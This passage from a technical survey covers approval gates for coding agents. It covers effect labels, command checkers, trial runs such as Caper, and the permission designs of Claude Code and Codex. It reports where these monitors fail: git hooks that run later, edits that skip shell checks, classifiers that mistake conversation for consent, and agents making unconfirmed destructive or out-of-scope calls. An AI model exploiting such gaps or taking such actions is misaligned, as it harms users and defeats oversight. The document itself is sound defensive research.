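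Odersky and colleagues report that agents wrote code under these restrictions with no significant loss in task performance, and that the type system reliably prevented information leaks and malicious side effects. The guarantee holds only if the compiler, the capability library and the runtime are all correct. TACIT checks only the Scala code that the agent submits to it, so an agent with a separate shell tool could run commands unchecked.

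A git hook shows the limit. The Scala compiler treats the text of a hook as a String, which holds no capabilities, so the hook has the same type as any harmless text. The program still needs a capability for the file it writes to, and the harness can refuse to grant one for Git's directory. That is a useful control over which programs can store a hook, but it doesn't show what the hook will do once Git runs it.

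### Labels on tools

Most agents call existing tools, and labelling each tool with its effect takes much less work than rewriting it in Scala or ETAS. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces a simulated environment, EffectWorld, in which every tool has one of four labels. A pure tool only computes something from its arguments, a read tool reads stored data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something that nobody can take back. The destructive label depends on an action's consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

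Each tool also has a flag for whether it is idempotent, meaning that repeating a call leaves the same state as making it once. Each also has a footprint, which lists the resources a call reads and writes and is filled in from the call's arguments. A program can then replay an agent's calls and check, without human judgement or a second model, that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent repeated no write that isn't idempotent, and that it read the current data before changing it.

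The labels were much less useful to the agent itself. Before training, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. Training on examples from EffectWorld reduced this to zero. But on 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools, the untrained model made 7 such calls and a trained version made 24. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the tools it knew. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training lowered the count from 24 to 19, but the difference was not statistically significant. A different change to the training data, meant to teach the model to decline when no tool fits, raised the count to 64.

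These models are small, the largest with about four billion parameters, and a frontier model might make better use of the same labels. Still, it seems safer to have the harness enforce a label than to rely on the agent to act on it. The replay program had one advantage, because the people who built the simulated tools also wrote the labels and could make sure they were correct.

The labels in everyday use come from MCP, the protocol that connects agents to outside tools. A server can annotate a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world (meaning that it deals with outside systems). According to Kovalenko and Redchych, these annotations are advisory hints under the specification. They also cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that servers supply the annotations widely but that they are too coarse to show what a call does.

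Neither set of labels covers the formatter hook's most important property, which is that it runs later. Under EffectWorld's labels, adding the hook is a write, because someone can delete the file afterwards, and it is idempotent. Under MCP's, it isn't read-only, but it destroys nothing, is safe to repeat and contacts no outside system. These are about the mildest labels that an action can get if it changes anything.

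Stored actions can also be hard to classify as either write or destructive. If a tool schedules an email for tomorrow morning, the action is a write while the user can still cancel it, but it becomes destructive once the email reaches other people. Someone labelling the tool would have to pick one, and the sensible choice is to label it by what happens at the trigger, because the user may not look at the email again before then.

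| Description | What it applies to | Can it express "sets something up to run later"? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent effect (Lucassen) | A function's type | Yes, for functions in the checked language |
| Escaping effects and request summary (ETAS) | A function's type | Yes, for ETAS functions, but a stored script appears only as a write |
| Capability list (Scala 3) | The type of a function or other value | Partly, since it shows what a stored function could reach, but a script is plain text |
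| Pure, read, write, destructive (EffectWorld) | A tool | No |
| Footprint (EffectWorld) | A call, through its arguments | Only together with a list of trigger locations |
| Read-only, destructive, idempotent, open-world (MCP) | A tool | No |

The footprint is the most promising of the low-overhead options. A label on a whole tool can't distinguish a hook from a README file, because the agent writes both with the same editing tool. A footprint names the file, so a harness can look it up in its inventory of triggers and treat a match as an arming action. This works for tools whose arguments include the path. In EffectWorld, any argument unknown at the time of the check becomes a wildcard that matches everything. A general shell tool would produce wildcards constantly, so every command would look like a possible arming action.

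### Where the checking stops

Lucassen made effect checking tractable by having programmers declare some of the effects in advance. The compiler can then verify those declarations exactly instead of estimating the effects of arbitrary code. Shell commands and configuration files have no such declarations, and the effects of a startup file also depend on what is installed on the machine.

An effect system can treat a file like that as plain data or as an unknown function. Treating it as data makes storing it an ordinary write with no later effects, so every deferred harm gets through. The latent effect of an unknown function is anything that the account running it could do. That bound is correct, but it is the same for a formatter hook as for a hook that deletes the project, so a gate that relied on it would have to stop both or neither. To distinguish them, the gate has to predict or observe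 what the particular program does.

Hand-written declarations about code the compiler doesn't check can also be wrong. For example, the Scala compiler lets a library's programmer mark a module as safe and take responsibility for the claim. If someone declares that a formatter only writes source files, but it also downloads plugins, every description that builds on that declaration will be wrong, however carefully the compiler checks the rest.

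Even with correct declarations, a safe effect system can list effects that don't occur on a given run. Lucassen gives the example of a conditional, which runs one of two branches. The system can't determine in advance which one will run, so it counts the effects of both, a rule he calls "rather conservative". A formatter that contacts an update server once a month would therefore be listed as having a network effect on every run. Wadler and Thiemann treat an effect as an upper bound, and the capability lists in Scala and the summaries in ETAS are upper bounds too.

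Including rare effects can exaggerate what a stored item does, but a description that left them out would be wrong whenever they occurred. However, an approval gate that stopped every stored item whose possible effects included network access or changes to many files would also stop harmless edits, including many ordinary formatter hooks.

More precise descriptions reduce the problem. "Writes to source files in this project" raises fewer alarms than "writes to files". Regions gave the 1986 system roughly this kind of precision. Lucassen's system can also omit an effect that no outside code could detect, such as when a function allocates memory, uses it and never exposes it to other code. By the same reasoning, an approver needn't worry about a hook that creates a private temporary file and deletes it before finishing.

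For cases that remain uncertain, the ETAS monitor is attractive because it observes which branch the program takes at run time. But the monitor has to be running when the program does. The harness can start one while the agent is working. When the developer commits from an ordinary terminal that evening, the hook runs unmonitored unless someone has set up Git to start a monitor with it.

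## Finding out what an action will do before deciding

To find out what a shell command will do, an approver can read it, predict its effects from the project's files, or run it somewhere safe and observe the result.

### Reading the command

The command's text is the easiest evidence to get. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that relies almost entirely on it. The checker rewrites a shell command into a standard form and scores its structure, the kind of program it calls, the paths it touches and its match with 139 risky patterns, 92 of which come from ATT&CK. It allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high ones. A language model decides most of the cases in between. The checker has the locations of the workspace and the home directory, but not the user's request or any earlier step.

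On 549 test commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and stopped 0.91% of the safe ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. When Liu and colleagues removed the path check from a version that uses only fixed rules, detection fell from 75.9% to 52.7%. The path check treats reading an ordinary system file as routine and writing to a system-wide startup file as persistence. The text of a command can therefore be good evidence that it is an arming action, if the command names the file.

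A command's text is much weaker evidence of what the command will do when it runs other code. Wu and colleagues tested CARE on tasks in which a user asks a coding agent to run a project tool, and the tool also damages a file the user never mentioned. The damage occurred in 69.6% of tasks with CARE and 71.6% with no approval.

A short proof by Zhang and colleagues shows that better rules can't make up for missing information. Suppose two runs give an approver exactly the same information, but the right decision is to allow one and block the other. The approver allows each run with the same probability, p, so it blocks each with a probability of at most 1 − p. Its chances of being right about the two runs add up to at most 1, so it can't be certain of getting both right. Deciding at random only moves errors from one run to the other. The approver needs information that differs between the runs,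 such as the contents of the script.

### Predicting effects from project files

Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that looks for this information before anything runs. It reads package and build files, editor tasks, MCP configuration, git hooks and the scripts these refer to. It then predicts which of six kinds of effect a command will have: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers, or using MCP.

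Across the researchers' 111 pairs of approvals and execution traces, general knowledge about each type of command cut the number of approval records that missed an observed effect from 40 to 17. Adding the project's files reduced it to 13. For git hooks, general knowledge completed all 3 of the incomplete records, out of 11 in total. For MCP servers, it completed none of the 6 incomplete records, and the project's files completed 2. All 13 remaining incomplete records came from test cases the researchers had built. In 11 runs of real public projects, the count fell from 10 to 2 with general knowledge and to 0 with the project's files.

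Those traces already existed, so the researchers also tested the program on new cases. They froze its code, chose 18 workflows from 18 repositories that were new to it, and recorded its predictions before running any of them. Half of the workflows were low-risk controls. One workflow failed during setup, which left 17.

Recall is the share of observed effects that the program had predicted, and precision is the share of predicted effects that occurred, both averaged over the workflows. Recall was 0.926, compared with 0.770 from the command alone, and precision was 0.941 in both cases. Missed effects fell from 10 to 3, all of them file changes. The result is good, but 17 workflows is a small sample. An earlier version of the program had a recall of 0.694 and a precision of 0.732 on 12 other workflows, and the researchers used its errors on those to improve it.

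As a defence, Zhang and colleagues add the prediction to the approval record before anyone decides, along with digital fingerprints of the files it came from. The approver can then see that an install command is likely to change files or use the network. Making the prediction took 12 milliseconds or less in nearly all repeated runs, and about 170 milliseconds when the program had to start up first.

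The predictions were less successful as a basis for deciding when to interrupt. The rule that the researchers had chosen in advance required another approval if the files showed that a command would start further steps, add an effect or cause a warning. These conditions were met in 17 of the 18 cases. Yet 9 of the 17 workflows that ran had no kind of effect beyond those already evident from the command. Users already accept nearly all permission prompts, and prompting them this often would probably make them even less attentive. In a later analysis of the same data, a rule with stricter conditions required approval in only 7 of the 18 cases, but it did not require approval in 2 of the 7 workflows where a prediction from the command alone had missed an effect.

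The six kinds of effect are also too broad for some decisions. For example, one formatter hook might stage only the files it was meant to format, while another stages everything in the project. Both start a process and change files, so they would get the same prediction.

A language model can predict effects in more detail, but more detailed predictions don't guarantee better decisions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When a predicted violation could block an action, agents followed the safety rules more closely in the digital workflows, by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but results were mixed in the household tasks. Token use, which largely determines the cost of running a model, rose about sixfold in the digital workflows and threefold in the household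 tasks. When the agent received the prediction only as advice, two of the four models followed the rules less closely than with no prediction.

The predictions also became less reliable further into the future. Zhao and colleagues tested up to six actions, counting the current one, but a git hook may first run hundreds of actions later, in a session that the predicting model has no information about. Some of the safety benefit remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of the benefit came from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

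### Running the command first

A trial run makes it possible to observe an action's effects instead of predicting them. The idea is older than coding agents. Sun's *One Way Isolation* proposed safe environments where administrators could test a change before making it on a working system. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, does a trial run of every shell command that an agent proposes.

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
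2. It runs the command in that container, with the network disabled and a time limit, and withholds the output from the agent. A tracing tool records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or a connection.
3. Caper condenses the trace into a short effects report.
4. A language model reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a brief reason.
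5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the result of the trial. Caper disables the network because restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has already left the machine.

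The approver sees a short report rather than the full trace, because most of the trace records routine events such as programs loading their libraries. On SABER, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and what a process read before it wrote or sent anything. For small text files, it also shows which lines changed. In one case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside servers. The approver couldn't see either step in the command, but the report included both, and the approver blocked the action.

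### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

To test whether seeing a command's effects helps, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which the command itself didn't reveal them. They adapted the tasks from 13 small projects in the tests for YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent review and undo its own changes. In each task, a user asks the agent to run a tool, which does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user didn't mention. The tool may be a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

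Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command, but with a tool that does only what the user asked. Blocking the tool in a safe twin is a mistake. This design measures whether an approver can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, because an approver that just blocks more actions will also block more twins.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including YoloFS, CARE and three guardrail models (language models trained to classify content or actions as safe or unsafe). Caper's approver and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode used the same underlying model. In the table, a harmful outcome is a task in which the specified damage occurred.

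| System | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (guardrail model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (guardrail model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guardrail model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
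| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE blocked the damaging command in 2.0% of dangerous tasks and the same command in 2.0% of twins. Both figures were 8.8% for TS-Guard and 3.9% for auto mode. From the proof by Zhang and colleagues, one would expect such equal rates from approvers that can't tell a dangerous task from its twin. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and 1.0% of twins.

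For someone building a gate, the most useful comparison keeps the approving model fixed and varies the evidence. These results come from the same dangerous tasks and twins.

| What the approver received | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
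| Full conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Using predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than using observed ones, with 4 harmful outcomes in 102 tasks instead of 8. But the approver that relied on predictions also blocked 63 of the 102 twins. The predicting model could read up to 16 files but no compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin whose tool was compiled and about half of those whose tool had readable code. Wu and colleagues think that predictions leave the approver uncertain, which makes it more likely to block. In the approval-record study, fairly accurate predictions also led to a request for approval nearly every time.

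The approver did best when it saw only the command and the observed effects. That probably wouldn't hold in ordinary work, where users often do want files deleted. In these tasks, damaging the unmentioned file is always wrong, so the approver hardly needs information about what the user wanted.

Observed effects also don't make up for an approving model's poor judgement. When the researchers substituted a weaker model, adding observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% of twins, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

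### What Caper costs

Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about as long as the same model took without the effects report, so most of the delay comes from the model. The trial run added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, which adds up to more than half a minute of waiting. Model use cost $0.019 per task, over two-thirds of it for the approver. That share would be smaller with a more expensive agent.

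Caper also interrupts agents more often than the 1.0% figure suggests, because that figure covers only the command that runs the tool. In the tests with hidden damage, Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 of the tasks were dangerous, so at least five of the blocked tasks were twins. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands. Many of those blocks were surely correct, since every SABER task contains a danger, but agents safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%).

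Wu and colleagues built the tests with hidden damage themselves and corrected SABER's scoring because they found it marked some harmless runs as harmful. Caper still led under the original scoring, with harmful outcomes in 9.0% of tasks, compared with 16.0% for the best of the six other systems. Each system attempted each task only once, so the results include some chance variation.

Fixed rules can also be applied to a trial run. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, traces it, and keeps the changes only if they comply with a formal policy. It also labels files, and the labels carry over to later commands. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a status report, the report becomes confidential too. Tether then blocks an upload of the report that it would have allowed before the copy.

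In tests on two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes runs that involve background services or database queries, which Tether can block but can't trace in detail. This is an important gap for stored actions because an agent can set up a background service to run later.

### When the harm comes later

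Suppose an agent working under Caper uses a shell command to write the formatter hook. The trial run creates one file, and the hook doesn't run because nobody commits anything. The effects report shows a new file in Git's hooks directory, along with its contents because the file is small.

Caper's instructions tell the approver to consider behaviour that a command sets up for a later install, build, commit or startup. They also warn that a command isn't necessarily safe just because the report shows no network connection. This is good advice, but the approver still has to predict what the hook will do by reading it. The results with safe twins don't show how well the approver would predict this, because all the hidden damage in those tests happened as soon as the tool ran.

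Caper checks only shell commands, so it doesn't check the action if the agent writes the hook with its editing tool. It leaves edits to the harness, which can judge them only from the tool call. Wu and colleagues point out that Caper will observe harmful code from an edit when a later command runs it. This works if the agent makes the next commit, because the hook then runs inside Caper's container, but not if the developer commits from an ordinary terminal.

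SABER's persistence tasks give some evidence about arming actions. Harmful outcomes occurred in 11 of the 54 tasks (20.4%) without approval, 5 (9.3%) with CARE and 4 (7.4%) with Caper. Caper therefore prevented only one more than CARE, which reads only the command. Arming actions are often recognizable from where they write, which may be why Caper's trial run added so little. SABER's scoring of these tasks relies largely on the commands the agent ran, so the figures measure how often an agent set something up, not how much damage resulted later.

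Caper did worse on the same tasks inside Claude Code, with harmful outcomes in 18.5%, compared with 16.7% for auto mode. A likely reason is that Claude Code gives the agent an editing tool, which Caper didn't check. In the main SABER tests, the agent had only a shell. A builder who adds trial runs for shell commands therefore still needs a check on edits to the locations in the inventory.

Prediction has an advantage here because it doesn't require the trigger to occur. The program by Zhang and colleagues already reads git hooks and the scripts they call. A gate could run a similar program when an agent writes a hook and tell the approver, for instance, that the hook will use the network at the next commit. The researchers tested their program on commands that were about to run, so its accuracy for stored items is unknown.

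### Rehearsing the trigger

A trial run can reveal a deferred effect if the event that triggers it happens during the run. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe try, a tool that runs a command in a private view of the real file system, lists the changes and lets the user keep or discard them. They used it to make commits in five repositories whose pre-commit hooks had unwanted effects. The hooks ran inside the private view, so try captured their file changes before any reached the real files. The commits took at most 1.3 times as long as usual.

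The tool can also hold the changes from one command and run another command on top of them. Lamprou and colleagues use this to work out which commands depend on each other, but an approval gate could use it too. The gate could add the formatter hook in the private view, make a practice commit on top, and show the approver what both steps changed. If the hook staged a scratch file, the approver could see that before the hook was added to the real project.

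Some commands have a dry-run mode, which reports what they would do without doing it. These modes took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 seconds for try, but their reports can be incomplete. The dry-run mode of rsync, a program for copying files, left out changes to rsync's own log that try reported. A startup file or git hook has no dry-run mode unless its author wrote one.

A commit, a build or a new shell session is fairly easy to rehearse. A CI workflow that publishes software is much harder, because a realistic rehearsal would need the real credentials and might publish something. Disabling the network makes a rehearsal safer but less accurate. For example, a formatter that downloads a plugin would fail at the download, so the approver would not see what the plugin does.

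Even an accurate rehearsal shows only one run. Wu and colleagues warn that a tool may behave differently at another time or in another environment, and that someone could deliberately delay the harm until after the check. A rehearsal can also miss accidental harm. If the developer creates a scratch file containing a password next week, the hook will add it to a commit, but a practice commit today can't show that. The hook will also run with the developer's full access, which the rehearsal sandbox should not have.

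Databases have stored triggers too, and one defence checks their effects when they run. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied approval records) gives the example of an agent marking an invoice as paid, which causes a stored database rule to add a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the changes in an unfinished transaction, compares them with the approved change, finds the extra notification and cancels everything. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and prevented every incorrect one from being saved. It can do this because every route the agent could use to make a lasting change is either observed or blocked, whereas a developer's terminal usually has no such control.

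EffectMatch classifies an outcome as indeterminate when it can't establish that it observed every relevant change. A gate for arming actions could use the same category. If a trial run wrote the formatter hook without running it, "one file changed" would be accurate but could easily reassure an approver. Adding "effects at commit not observed" would show that the approver still has to rely on a prediction, ask for a rehearsal or refuse the edit.

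## Deciding when the file is written

When an agent proposes to write the formatter hook, the gate can allow the edit, refuse it, or send it to a person or a classifier for review. This may be the gate's only chance to block the hook, since commits that the developer makes from an ordinary terminal don't pass through the gate.

### Allow, ask, classify or refuse

Allowing an edit takes no extra work and is right for most of what a coding agent writes. It is riskier for a file that nobody will review later, such as a hook in Git's own directory.

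The user knows things that no project file contains, such as whether they want a hook at all. Approval of a stored action often depends on this, because the user may not want anything permanent even if the code is good. But people answer approval questions well only if they are asked rarely and can tell from the question what will happen later.

A classifier can compare every edit with the user's request in a few seconds, without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. But it has to infer what the user wants from the conversation, and if it misinterprets a certain kind of request, it will probably do so every time.

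Refusing takes no judgement, so it is suitable when nobody is there to ask. The agent can still fix the formatting and write out the hook it would have added, so the developer only has to install it. But developers who have to install hooks by hand every day will start looking for a mode in which the agent doesn't refuse.

### Claude Code's order of decisions

Claude Code uses all four answers. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the harness runs each action through a fixed sequence of steps and stops at the first one that produces a decision.

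1. The harness applies the user's own rules. It checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules.
2. It allows read-only actions and file edits in the working directory, except for writes to protected paths.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier. A few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, have a separate check.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness gives the agent a reason, usually the name of the rule. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it goes back to asking the user.

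An edit to a source file therefore passes at step 2 without review. The formatter hook goes to the classifier instead, because Git's directory is a protected path.

Claude Code sends a write to a protected path to the classifier even when an allow rule matches it. On entering auto mode, it also suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every shell command. If a rule requires a prompt, Claude Code applies it before the classifier and always asks the user. Anthropic recommends such rules for anyone who wants a person to check every push before it happens. A team that wants to see each new hook could use the same kind of rule.

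The answer also depends on the permission mode. This table combines the main modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | Ordinary edit in the working directory | Write to a protected path |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Accept edits | Allows | Asks the user |
| Auto | Allows | Asks the classifier |
| Don't ask | Refuses unless the user approved it in advance | Refuses |
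| Bypass permissions | Allows | Allows |

There is also a restricted kind of session in which the classifier can't approve writes to protected paths.

Agents can write files through the shell as well as through an editing tool. When a command redirects its output into a file, Claude Code checks the destination against the protected paths, just as it would for a direct edit, according to Anthropic. In Manual mode, Claude Code also asks for approval when a command changes to another directory and runs Git there, even if both parts are read-only, because Git might run that directory's hooks.

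### Protected paths and what triggers them

Anthropic says protected paths are meant to prevent accidental damage to repository state and Claude's own configuration, but the list covers much more than that. Most of its entries belong to a class of trigger in the inventory, and the grouping below follows those classes.

| Class of trigger | Protected files and directories |
|---|---|
| Git hooks and Git settings | `.git`, `.config/git`, `.gitconfig`, `.gitmodules`, and the files of the hook managers Husky, pre-commit and Lefthook |
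| Shell startup and logout files | `.profile` and the startup, alias and logout files of the Bash and Zsh shells |
| Per-directory environment files | `.envrc` |
| Package managers | `.yarn`, `.npmrc` and the settings files of Yarn, pnpm and Bun |
| Build tools | `.cargo`, `.mvn`, and settings for Bazel and for the Gradle and Maven wrappers |
| Editors and development containers | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.devcontainer`, `.devcontainer.json` |
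| Search and code-analysis tools | `.ripgreprc`, `pyrightconfig.json` |
| The agent's settings, add-ons and tool servers | `.claude`, `.claude.json`, `.mcp.json`, add-on directories, and settings files named when the session started |

Scheduled jobs, services and login items are missing, but they are normally stored outside the project, where step 2 doesn't automatically allow edits. The classifier then applies its own rule. In March, Anthropic listed installing persistence, such as scheduled jobs and login keys, among the things the classifier blocks by default.

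Ordinary build scripts and tests are missing too. The limit seems reasonable, because an agent could hardly work if every change to a test needed approval, but it means that this stored code gets no check when the agent writes it.

Claude Code's protection of the `.claude` directory has documented exceptions. It doesn't cover the extra working copies of a repository that Claude makes for itself, the current session's plan files, a background session's scratch directory, or the Markdown files in which an agent keeps its memory. The memory exception matters most here, because the note that it is always safe to reset the test database would go into memory without review, and a later session would read it. But a prompt for every note would interrupt people too often, and a note can do harm only through later actions, which the gate will check if it is still running. In restricted sessions, Claude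 Code protects memory files too.

When Claude tries to write to the project's `.claude` folder, the prompt may let the user allow all edits to that folder for the rest of the session. This option deserves some care because the settings Claude writes under it remain after the session ends.

### Approval has to name the effect

By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks committing or pushing certain changes that would cause harm when they run. The rule covers changes that would send secrets or sensitive data outside the repository, such as a CI workflow that passes a password to a new destination. It also covers changes that would make a deployment expose more, such as making a private package public.

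The classifier applies this rule on every branch, whether or not the commit or push starts the workflow. The condition for lifting the block is unusual. According to Anthropic, clearing it "requires naming the execution effect, not only the commit or push". A user who writes "commit this and push it" has approved only the immediate effect. To clear the block, the user would have to write something like "yes, the release workflow should send the signing key to the new build server".

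This rule comes closer than any other published rule to approving the deferred effect itself. Applying it is like reading the effect on the arrow in a function's type, which occurs when the function is called, as well as the ∅ beside it, which means there is no immediate effect. The classifier has to work out what the change will do when it runs, and the user has to show that they know what it will do.

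The rule covers only leaks and exposure, so a builder would need another rule for stored actions that do other kinds of harm, such as a workflow that deletes the wrong database. It applies at the commit or push, which is early enough for a CI workflow because it can't run on the server until somebody pushes it. But a hook in Git's own directory is never part of a commit, so the check has to come when the agent writes the file.

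Other approvals given in conversation work similarly. The user's message must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. Telling Claude that it may force-push (overwrite the history on a server) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. A restriction can be simpler. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads restrictions from the conversation at each check, so a restriction can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

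### Codex, and two other products

Codex relies more on refusing the write. According to OpenAI, the sandbox keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` and their contents read-only, even inside folders where the agent can write. If `.git is a small file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. The operating system enforces the limit, so it applies however a command is written. An agent that tries to write the formatter hook fails and has to request permission to act outside the sandbox. It also needs permission to make an ordinary commit, because Git stores commits in the protected directory.

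With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers such requests instead of the user. It reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. The reviewer can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions where policy permits. It can allow a high-risk action only with enough authorization from the user, and it must always deny critical-risk actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it changes only who answers the requests.

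The reviewer therefore never sees an action that the sandbox already permits. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests stay inside the workspace and so would not reach the reviewer. Codex's list of protected paths is also much shorter than Claude Code's. It covers Git's directory and the agent's own configuration, and Codex treats changes to other workspace files as ordinary edits. Editing a shell startup file in the home directory does require approval, because that file is outside the workspace.

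Vibe Code, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, allows file edits by default and asks before most shell commands. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, the agent does ask before editing a path outside the working directory or the environment files `.env` and `.envrc`. It asks about the environment files even if the user has set the editing tool to "always".

Vibe Code also checks whether the user has marked a project's folder as trusted when it loads stored configuration. Until the user has done so, it ignores the project's agent settings, skills, hooks and instruction files. The trust dialog lists the files it found but doesn't analyse them. Mistral tells users to review a project's configuration again whenever it changes, so the most important step depends on the user remembering it.

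The scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lists the places an agent can write freely, rather than the files to protect. By default, agents can edit the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt, but a write anywhere else in the home directory always prompts. The paper's stated reason is that an unprompted write to a shell profile or to the agent's configuration could change the agent's own permissions. With this default, nobody has to list every startup file, but triggers inside the project still need a list.

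### Published error rates

The companies' own figures come from quite different samples. The Codex figures are from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI.

| Gate | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, people | Permission prompts in ordinary use | 93% accepted |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% false blocks |
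| Claude Code, auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Codex, Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | 99.1% approved |
| Codex, Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught |
| Codex, Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% caught |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from 52 actions in real sessions where Claude went too far. With so few actions, the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something in the conversation for consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

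In Trębacz and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, which doesn't measure its overall accuracy. The remaining 0.9% is roughly a false-block rate if the users were right, but user approval is a weak standard when users approve nearly everything. The synthetic cases cover unwanted data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations, and some stored triggers would count as weakened security.

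None of these results measures deferred harm on its own. Anthropic has a rule against persistence but gives no separate score for it, and OpenAI combines its categories. Wu and colleagues come closest with their persistence tasks, but they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's default.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues report newer and much worse figures in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches. The requests deliberately left the limits unclear. For example, a user might ask for old experiment files to be deleted without saying that only their own should be. The researchers recorded each action that reached a product's checker, then submitted the same actions again with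 one sentence stating the limits added to the request.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorized actions blocked | Missed with limits stated | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so no approver could have applied it. The rates also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions with the original requests, it missed 16, up from 13 the first time.

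Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Codex missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual reviewer and 82 with a stronger one. A stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer the classifier's detailed question, which the harness counts as a block. False blocks on 224 authorized actions also rose, from 23 to 134.

The study also found that showing the approver the tool outputs helped when the request stated the limits of what the user permitted. In a common test procedure with nine models, adding tool outputs to the approver's view cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the request stated those limits. Without stated limits, the miss rate stayed about the same, at 62% with tool outputs and 58% without them.

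These tasks all do their damage immediately, so the rates don't carry over to hooks, though the lesson probably does. "Fix the formatting" doesn't mention hooks, so an approver has to guess whether it permits one. A standing instruction that the agent may not add anything that runs later unless the user names it would remove the guesswork. It might also change what agents try to do, since the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. However, the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and a real user's instructions will be less complete.

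### What the rates mean over 10,000 actions

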